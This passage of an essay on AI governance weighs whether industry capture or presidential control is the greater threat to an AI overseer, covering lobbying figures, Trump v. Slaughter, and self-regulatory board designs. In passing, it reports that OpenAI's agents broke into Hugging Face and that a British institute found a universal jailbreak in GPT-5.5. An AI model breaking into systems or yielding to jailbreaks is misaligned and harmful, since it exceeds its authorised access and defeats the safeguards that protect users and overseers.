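| Chance that the policymaker knows the right rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that the policymaker can still get it adopted | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of both | 18% | 30% | 16% |

Even with perfect timing, the policymaker has only a 30% chance of success. Callander suggests two ways to improve the odds.

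One option is to create an independent agency early and let it write the rules later. To take away the agency's powers in the United States, the industry would then have to overcome obstacles such as the filibuster, which in practice requires 60 of 100 senators to agree before most laws can pass. Callander concedes that the industry might capture the agency instead. He thinks a new agency devoted to AI would reduce that risk, and that legislators should decide in advance whether lawyers, economists or engineers will run it. If the agency in the example had a 70% chance of resisting capture until year 5, the chance of getting the right rule would rise to 56%. With only a 30% chance of resisting, it would be 24%, and the policymaker would do better to legislate in year 3.

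The other way is to stop economic power from turning into political power. A government could, for example, separate the richest parts of the industry from the parts that employ many voters and enjoy public sympathy. Callander hopes that competing companies would then lobby against one another and reveal useful information. In Laffont and Tirole's model, however, pressure from several groups can add to the damage instead of cancelling out.

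Callander's problem differs from time inconsistency because his policymaker always wants the right rule but loses the power to impose it. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the government can still refuse to build a levee but no longer wants to. The AI industry's growth therefore fails part 3 of the earlier test, because it changes what the policymaker can do, not what would be best.

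The remedy is different too. An official who weighed harm exactly as society does would be good enough, as long as companies couldn't overpower them, so the agency doesn't need a conservative delegate. A binding promise would do little good, since nobody knows in year 1 what to promise.

Both problems could occur together. The more an economy depends on AI, the less willing a government will be to block a model, even if it is immune to lobbying. From the outside, a government that has changed its mind for this reason looks much like one that has lost a fight with the industry. But Callander's agency would help only a government that has lost such a fight, because a change of mind would need an overseer stricter than the government.

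Callander's argument is weakest in assuming that political power grows steadily with the industry. He lists four sources of that power: the number of votes an industry can deliver, public sympathy, money, and voters in electorally important places. The boom has brought AI companies plenty of money and influence, but it has created few permanent jobs. It has also brought them opponents, and by 2026 many voters blamed data centres for their electricity bills.

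### What the companies spend

AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

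The growth in lobbying spending comes mostly from the newer companies. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google and Microsoft spent more than either, but about as much as in earlier years.

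These sums are tiny for the companies. Together, the three spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, about 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue alone that quarter. If lobbying works at all, they could easily afford to do far more.

Campaign spending is much larger. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which campaigns for tighter limits on money in politics, thinks the donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry. Callander calls that industry an "alarming example" because it became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

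The AI industry's copy seems to have worked less well. After the November vote, Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules had done well. This is the best evidence against the view that companies will buy the policy they want. But campaign spending can influence politicians without deciding elections. A legislator who has watched an industry spend millions against a colleague may drop a bill to avoid the same treatment, and election results would not show this.

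The money also doesn't all come from opponents of regulation. POGO reports that some of the companies want more oversight, and both the lobbying and the campaign totals include Anthropic, which has called for a legal power to block unsafe models. By contrast, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

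A company's public support for regulation doesn't reliably predict how it will lobby. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but OpenAI opposed a California safety bill 15 months later. Anthropic also opposed the bill at first, then said after it was changed that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The governor vetoed it. A company that objects to a particular bill may still sincerely want regulation, but it may also keep finding fault with every bill that has a chance of passing.

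### Jobs, access and computing power

Spending records leave out much of what worries people in AI policy. For a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, meaning they shape which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mostly feared weak rules or no rules, whereas the companies Stigler described wanted rules that kept competitors out. The interviews can show how companies might gain influence, but not how often they succeed.

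People also move between the companies and government. Jade Leung left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, later joined Anthropic, and former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI hired Dean Ball after he had advised the Trump administration. None of these moves shows that anyone favoured a company while in office. An overseer with no former industry staff might also struggle to understand what it was testing.

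Officials may be lenient because they hope for a similar job. A company that hints at a job has a time-inconsistency problem of its own, since it gains nothing by hiring an official who has already done the favour. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows why jobs may nevertheless work better than bribes. Everyone can see whom a company hires, so a company that hires lenient officials builds a reputation for rewarding them. De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually better to let officials take such jobs depending on what they reported in office than to ban the jobs. For instance, an AI overseer could let officials join a developer immediately if they had voted to block its model, but make them wait if they had approved its models.

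An overseer also depends on the companies for its evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report on the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, as saying that the two groups worked unpaid and didn't have all the relevant files. OpenAI supplied the $400,000 in credits they needed to run its models. Frazier warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with enough computing power can hold developers to account.

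Governments have more money than METR but depend on AI companies in some of the same ways. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised official testers help, including early access and computing power. The company could withdraw that help, or provide it more slowly, if the testers' findings became inconvenient. Taxpayer-funded computing power and a legal right to see unreleased models would remove most of that leverage.

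### Who would defend a cautious overseer?

Central banks also regulate a rich industry that knows more than they do, yet many have kept inflation low for decades. Adam Posen, an American economist, argued in the 1990s that they succeeded because the financial industry itself opposed inflation. Banks that lend at fixed interest rates lose when inflation rises unexpectedly. If a bank lends 100 for ten years and inflation runs at 5% instead of the expected 2%, the repayment will be worth about 61 in today's money instead of 82. Posen found that countries whose financial industries were well placed to oppose inflation tended to have both independent central banks and low inflation. Once he took this opposition into account, legal independence no longer explained much of the difference in inflation between countries.

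His evidence is indirect, because he inferred the industry's opposition from features of each country's banking and political systems, such as whether it had a federal government. Those features could affect inflation in other ways. But the history of the Fed fits his account. Barkow records that when Congress was redesigning the Fed in 1935, the bankers' lobby argued that its board should have "absolute independence" from political considerations.

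If Posen is right, an AI overseer needs an industry that gains from caution as banks gain from stable prices. Insurers look promising because they pay for other people's accidents, but they can also refuse to cover AI, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to do so. A law requiring developers to insure against harm from their models would give insurers a stronger interest in safety. However, they would have little reason to care how much worse a catastrophe got once the damage exceeded the most they could have to pay.

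Banks have reason to fear models that can hack their systems, but many also lend to the companies building data centres, and they use AI themselves. A bank worried about hacking might also be satisfied with early access to a new model, which would let it fix its software before criminals gained the same abilities. It would then have no reason to support caution about other dangers, such as biological weapons.

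The most powerful potential allies are developers who want rules to bind their competitors. Stigler would expect established companies to welcome expensive rules that newcomers can't afford. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, in which a rule can make people safer and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the FDA's tests more easily than small companies can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business.

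Developers of this kind would help establish an overseer but might not defend it later. A leading developer gains when the overseer makes testing expensive for everyone, but loses when the overseer blocks its own model. Callander adds that early leaders may lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach, even if a different one would be better. Banks are more dependable allies of a central bank because they still dislike inflation when the central bank acts against it.

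Campaigners and worried voters are the remaining groups that might counter the industry's influence. The 2026 elections suggest that they can sometimes win against the industry's spending. But by Stigler's reasoning, their attention should fade between elections, while developers will still be talking to the overseer every week.

### When central banks supervised the banks

Many central banks also supervise banks, checking that they lend prudently and treat customers fairly. An AI overseer would be more like a bank supervisor than like the officials who set interest rates, because it would spend its time telling particular companies what they may not do. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks did much worse at supervision than at setting interest rates.

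The Fed had the same protection from politicians in both jobs. A 1994 law gave it the power to ban unfair mortgage lending, but it adopted broad rules only in July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. The official American inquiry into the crisis treated this as the prime example of the authorities' failure. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and its staff told him that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. In 2010 Ireland's central bank reached a similar conclusion about supervision there.

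The Fed might have done little even without capture by the banks, because Alan Greenspan, its chair until 2006, believed that markets largely policed themselves. But that belief suited the banks, and the Fed's protection from politicians didn't correct it.

Commercial pressure was easier to see at two American supervisors that weren't central banks, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Both relied on fees from the institutions they supervised, which made them less dependent on Congress. But a bank could switch to a different supervisor and take its fees with it. Barkow describes how the two offices competed for banks by overriding state laws that protected consumers. If five developers paid equal fees to an AI overseer and could choose another one, a single departure would cost it a fifth of its income. Industry fees can therefore make an overseer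 more independent only if companies can't switch to another one.

More recent evidence from Europe is more favorable to central banks. *Implementing Borrower-Based Measures in the EU* (Durante, Milone and colleagues, 2025) covers limits on mortgages in the 27 EU countries from 2014 to 2024. Where the central bank alone set the limits, the maximum loan as a share of the home's price was on average 11 percentage points lower for first-time buyers and 13 points lower for others. For a first-time buyer of a €300,000 home, that means a minimum deposit about €33,000 larger. These central banks kept the tighter limits even though such limits lose banks business and draw complaints from buyers.

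This is a correlation, and countries that gave their central banks the job may have been more cautious to begin with. Durante and her colleagues, who work at the ECB, also found that other authorities were more likely to impose limits when household debt was high, whereas central banks were about equally likely to do so at any level of debt. The figures begin in 2014, when the damage from careless lending was still a recent memory. An AI overseer would have to be strict with developers before any comparable disaster.

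## How elected officials can overrule an AI overseer, and which threat is greater

The main argument that politicians are the greater threat is that an elected government can replace an overseer's officials, rewrite their instructions or cut off their funding, while a company that wants leniency has to win those officials over with arguments, favours or the hope of a job. Winning them over takes time and may fail, whereas a president who can dismiss an overseer can reverse its decision within days. Companies also exert much of their influence through politicians, so an overseer beyond politicians' reach would be safer from companies too.

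In the United States, this case became much stronger on 29 June 2026.

### The end of most independent agencies

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of these faults.

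The Court held, six to three, that the commissioners' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. Officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them. The Court also overruled what remained of its 1935 decision upholding the same commission's protection.

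Roberts listed three powers that make the FTC an executive body. It writes rules with the force of law, it investigates companies and judges cases against them, and it sues for penalties in federal court. An AI overseer that set safety standards, ordered a developer to withhold a model and sought fines if the developer refused would have much the same powers. If Congress protected such an overseer from dismissal, the courts would probably strike down that protection and keep the rest of the law, as the Supreme Court has done before.

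The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its history. Roberts pointed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which influenced monetary policy without being fully under the president's control. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) writes that the Court traced the tradition back to a bank older than the Constitution. According to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026), Roberts also observed that "ruinous financial panics" followed when the country gave up an independent bank.

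This reasoning draws little from Kydland and Prescott. A lawyer could prove that AI oversight meets all four parts of the test for time inconsistency and still lose, because the Court relied on what earlier Congresses and presidents had done. As Mukunda points out, AI has no long traditions. Congress could try giving AI oversight to the Fed, but Roberts tied the exception to the tradition of those early banks, which does not include testing AI models.

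The ruling might still let Congress protect the head of an institute that tests models and publishes the results but can't block anything. Roberts distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. Like any advisory body, the institute would have influence only if ignoring its findings would embarrass the government.

Trump had been dismissing officials long before the ruling. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission was one of the agencies that lost members, according to the ABA Journal. The commission's work is closer to an AI overseer's than the Fed's is.

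Ordinary staff may also be vulnerable. In February 2026 the administration completed a policy that lets it reclassify 50,000 career civil servants and remove their protection from dismissal. Opponents have challenged the policy in court. Mukunda warns that if it survives, the government could fire a tester for finding that a favoured company's model is unsafe.

### New names for the safety institutes

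A government can also change what an overseer does without dismissing anyone. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023. Neither institute had its own statute, so a minister could change its purpose with an announcement.

British ministers changed the duties of their AI overseer in February 2025, when they renamed it the AI Security Institute. They told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included assessing foreign rivals' AI. It was also told to defend American companies against foreign regulation that the administration considered unnecessary, which requires it to advocate for the industry it inspects.

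Mukunda writes that the American body shifted its focus to voluntary testing and lost much of its technical staff. The shift is less significant than it sounds, because developers had never been obliged to submit their models. The loss of staff matters more, because an overseer that can't understand a model has to rely on what the developer says about it.

Neither government stopped testing for the most serious dangers. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) reports that Britain's institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a jailbreak that worked on every kind of request, and published the result. The American center tested GPT-5.6 a few months later. But a minister can direct an institute towards cyberattacks, or away from them, with only an announcement, whereas a president needs an act of Congress to change the Fed's goals.

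On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Gadinis). Some of this is surely bravado, but it is the opposite of Rogoff's idea that society gains by giving a decision to someone who will make it differently from the head of the government.

### A promise not to dismiss anyone

Three days before Trump's post, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, called for a new commission, preferably with five members. It would investigate developers, write rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Sunstein would like it to be independent but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to make it so. The president could instead publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for good cause. Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce this promise, "but still, it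 could be important".

The promise has the same weakness as a promise of low inflation. Suppose the commission is strict enough to block the fast model in the earlier game. Once that model exists, a president who shares society's aims gains 3 by replacing the commissioners with people who will approve it. If breaking the promise costs the president less than 3 in political damage, the president will replace them. The developer foresees this and builds the fast model, so society gets 3 instead of 6.

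Sunstein's suggestion works better if developers are merely unsure whether the president's promise will survive. In that game, a developer builds safely as long as it thinks the chance of a block is above two in seven. When the commission is certain to block a fast model, the promise is enough if developers think it has a one-in-three chance of surviving. A president could make such a promise tomorrow at no expense, which is not true of a constitutional amendment.

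A president's promise not to replace the commissioners would be least reliable when it mattered most. For the unusually important model in the earlier example, with benefits of 80 and expected harm of 50, the president would gain 30 by replacing them. The promise also binds only the president who makes it, so a developer whose model will be ready after the next election has to guess what the successor will do. And commissioners who doubt the promise may approve a model to keep their jobs, in which case the commission would achieve nothing even though the president kept the promise.

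Even enforceable protection from dismissal would do less for an AI overseer than for a central banker. If a government has to remove a central banker slowly and in public, people will come to expect inflation, so the government has little to gain from causing it. Advance warning of an AI overseer's dismissal doesn't make a finished model less valuable in this way. The model loses value as competitors catch up, but the government may still want it released after several months of hearings.

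The strongest bills before Congress would not make the regulator independent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, which would each put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. SAFE, which goes furthest, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. MONITOR would require a licence for each advanced model.

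Under any of these bills, the president could dismiss the official who decides. A statute would still restrain the president more than a promise would, because replacing a commerce secretary doesn't repeal the safety standard the secretary is supposed to apply. If a decision ignored the standard, a company or a state might also be able to challenge it in court.

### Moving the rules out of government

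Mukunda thinks AI companies should want a strong, insulated regulator for their own sake, because people won't accept AI for long unless they trust whoever checks it. The cautionary example is Boeing, which lobbied for looser oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. Two crashes of its 737 MAX then killed 346 people, and travel sites began letting customers avoid Boeing aircraft.

This is a good argument about the industry as a whole, but each developer would still want an exception for its own model. Mukunda also thinks the Court's ruling in *Slaughter* makes the non-partisan federal agency that the companies are lobbying for practically impossible.

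Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, draws the opposite conclusion. Because any federal regulator would answer to the president, he wants a private body to write safety standards and outside auditors to check that developers follow them. His model is accounting, where the profession set up a committee in 1973 to write international standards. Insiders ran it for decades, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who had given up their links to accounting firms. Securities regulators later gained a veto over who sits on it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

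Governments played a larger part in that story than his conclusion implies. A public regulator forced the club to reform, other regulators oversee the board's membership, and national laws make companies follow the standards. In the United States, the president can now dismiss the SEC's commissioners too. Gadinis's auditors might also be reluctant to fail the companies that hire them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares such arrangements with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis.

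A self-regulatory organisation would leave the government with more authority. This is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does for American brokers. Mark Thomas, who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed one for AI in April 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed another, paid for by the industry and run by independent technical experts. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but developers would later have to take part to sell in the United States. Claims Journal reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

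The Treasury's version of the AI regulator would have been a self-regulatory organisation reporting to the SEC. Officials drafted an executive order to create the organisation and circulated it within the administration, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 22 September, Fortune's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies. A week later, the White House instead announced a voluntary accord with the industry, which the vice president praised as a way to work with companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

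By early December the accord had some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A government task force led by the director of national intelligence, whom the president can dismiss, agreed the deadlines with the companies. The accord has replaced the self-regulatory organisation for now, though the administration doesn't seem to have announced that it has dropped the organisation.

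The accord has the auditors Gadinis wanted but not the common written standard he thinks is still needed. An auditor who checks each company against its own rules can find violations of those rules but can't tell whether the rules are too weak.

Graham Steele, a Treasury official under President Biden, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026) that a self-regulatory organisation could play a narrow part, but argues that it can never replace public oversight. He fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Thomas would reply that his organisation has a public supervisor with the power to step in. They therefore disagree largely about whether the supervisor would use that power and who really controls the organisation's board.

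### Who would control Thomas's board?

Thomas presents the board as the best protection from political swings that remains after *Slaughter*. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Because the board is private, only the board itself could dismiss them, not the president. Companies would elect some of the governors, but independent governors with no ties to the industry would outnumber those by two or three. FINRA, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

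A candidate for independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the independent ones. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects. But on a board with FINRA's numbers, five of the ten industry governors could stop any candidate they thought too strict. In the blocking game, they would have a strong incentive to reject anyone cautious enough to block a fast model. The independent governors could reject candidates who were too lenient, and the two sides might then settle on someone in between or fail to agree.

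Disagreement over appointments favours the companies. If three independent seats fell vacant and the industry governors rejected every replacement, they would outnumber the remaining independents by ten to nine. Thomas doesn't say what would happen in that deadlock. A rule that governors stay until their successors arrive would solve this problem, but the companies could still veto the successors.

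Even a full board would find it hard to pass a strict rule if all the companies opposed it. With 22 governors, a rule needs 12 votes. The table is based on the assumption that each independent governor has a 90% chance of supporting the rule and decides separately from the others.

| Industry governors in favour | Independent votes needed | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 12 of 12 | 28% |
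| 1 of 10 | 11 of 12 | 66% |
| 2 of 10 | 10 of 12 | 89% |
| 3 of 10 | 9 of 12 | 97% |

So much depends on whether the companies vote together. Thomas expects them to disagree, because a rule that is expensive for one developer may be cheap for another, which will want its rival inspected. That is plausible for a rule about how to store model weights, for example, but less so for one that would slow every developer down. The Council on Foreign Relations article also warns of "composition drift", in which a board's priorities change as its public members' interests gradually change.

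Thomas proposes other defences against capture. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the organisation, so no single developer could threaten its budget. If the board failed to produce an adequate rule, the supervisor could write one. Thomas would house the supervisor in the Commerce Department and accepts that it would follow the party in power, so this remedy for the companies' influence would bring back the president's.

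A developer whose model the organisation had blocked could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The decision would therefore reach an official whom the president can dismiss while a finished model is waiting for release, which is when the government's temptation in the blocking game is strongest. Sending appeals straight to court would avoid this, but American courts are wary of private bodies that exercise public power, and Thomas notes that enforcement without a government agency behind it would be legally doubtful.

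The board would be better at keeping rules stable. A new administration that wanted to change an existing rule would have to ask the board first, invite public comment, give its reasons and defend them in court, so an investor deciding whether to build a data centre would have some warning. Thomas's design does more to keep the promise to investors than the promise to block dangerous models. The companies have good reason to like it, because they gain from the first promise and lose from the second.

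### Companies that press the president

Lobbying and presidential control often work together. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump decided to shelve the testing order in May 2026 after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. BGR notes that the weaker order he signed in June added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted, and Thomas describes the Commerce Department as leaning towards industry.

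Several companies had planned to send executives to the May signing, according to Fortune (2026), so the industry wasn't united against the draft. The people who objected only had to persuade the president, without having to defeat those companies in public or persuade the officials who had written the order.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer wants a five-member commission to approve a dangerous model, and has an independent 20% chance of winning over each member. If the president can't dismiss the members, the developer needs three of them, and its chance of success is about 6%. If the president can dismiss them, the president in effect decides. With the same 20% chance of winning over the president, the developer is more than three times as likely to succeed.

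This overstates how much safer five members are than one. The five would hear the same arguments, read the same test results and perhaps hope for jobs at the same companies, so a developer that persuaded one would probably persuade others. If they always agreed, five protected officials would be no harder to persuade than one.

A president who can obstruct a developer can also ask it for favours in return for approval. The developer then supports the president in public, and the overseer learns which companies to treat gently. An official who gave in to the president would look captured by the company, although the president was responsible.

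### The case for elected control

With different numbers, the same calculation favors elected control. If the developer had a 60% chance of winning over each commissioner, it would succeed about 68% of the time against a protected commission. A president with only a 20% chance of giving in would then be much better for the public. Whether elected control protects or endangers the public therefore depends on whether companies find the president or the commissioners easier to persuade.

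Roberts makes the constitutional version of this argument in *Slaughter*. He writes that when one president is in charge, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire" if power is used badly. He adds that protection from the president doesn't free an agency from politics, because Congress usually gains the influence the president loses. A company that couldn't reach the overseer through the White House could still try the congressional committee that sets the overseer's budget. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, published by a legal group that opposes much regulation, Caruso (2026) complains that protected officials could make policy and judge disputes with "no meaningful check on their power".

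Recent history gives this view some support. The Fed's protection from politicians did not make it a tougher supervisor of banks before 2008. In June 2026, officials under the president's control acted against Anthropic and OpenAI much faster than a commission that had to give notice and hold hearings could have.

The FDA is better evidence, because it has been strict for decades although the president can dismiss its head at will. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices "strong" on accountability. The agency explains its decisions in public, answers to Congress and can order recalls. This is one researcher's rating, and most of the devices are narrow tools for reading scans. But the FDA also benefits from a law that bars anyone from selling a new drug until the agency approves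 it. A president who wants a drug on the market has to get officials to approve in writing a drug their own scientists may have rejected. In the American scheme for AI, a model goes on sale unless someone acts to stop it, so a lenient president can let it through by doing nothing.

Elections are a crude way to control an overseer, though. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and those who cared about AI in 2026 mostly cared about electricity bills, jobs and chatbots. They can't punish Trump himself, because the Constitution bars him from a third term. And if a lax decision adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster, voters will usually have nothing to notice before they vote. Roberts's argument depends on the public seeing that power has been used badly, and the public may see this too late for the dangers an AI overseer is meant to prevent.

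### How to tell which threat is greater

An overseer's decisions show who controls it mainly when the government and its AI companies disagree. If the overseer follows the government against the companies, politicians are the greater threat. If it goes easy on companies that the government wants to restrain, the greater threat is capture by those companies. If the government changes its mind after hearing from the companies and the overseer then follows, the two threats have combined.

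The pattern of decisions across companies would also help distinguish political control from capture. A politically controlled overseer should treat a president's friends and enemies differently, and that treatment should change soon after an election. A captured overseer should favour established developers over newcomers whichever party is in power. If an overseer became more lenient shortly before its officials left for industry jobs, that would also suggest capture. Researchers could collect reports of pressure on AI overseers, as Carola Binder did for 118 central banks, but only a handful of overseers exist so far, and most are about three years old.

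The limited evidence from the United States suggests that politicians are the greater threat. The government got its way against Anthropic within hours and against OpenAI without a formal order. It changed the purpose of its own testing body by announcement, and since June the president has been able to dismiss almost any regulator. Companies' greatest success so far, in May 2026, came from persuading the president. Capture by companies could still become the greater threat if Congress created an overseer with real powers and voters then lost interest.

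Britain may be different. Ministers there have as much formal control over the AI Security Institute as Trump has over the American center, but they have less power over developers, most of which are American. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies generally decide whether testers get access to a new model, and they grant it under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could therefore stop giving it access. The institute still published the jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5. If developers keep giving it early access after results like that, they have less influence over it than their control of access suggests.
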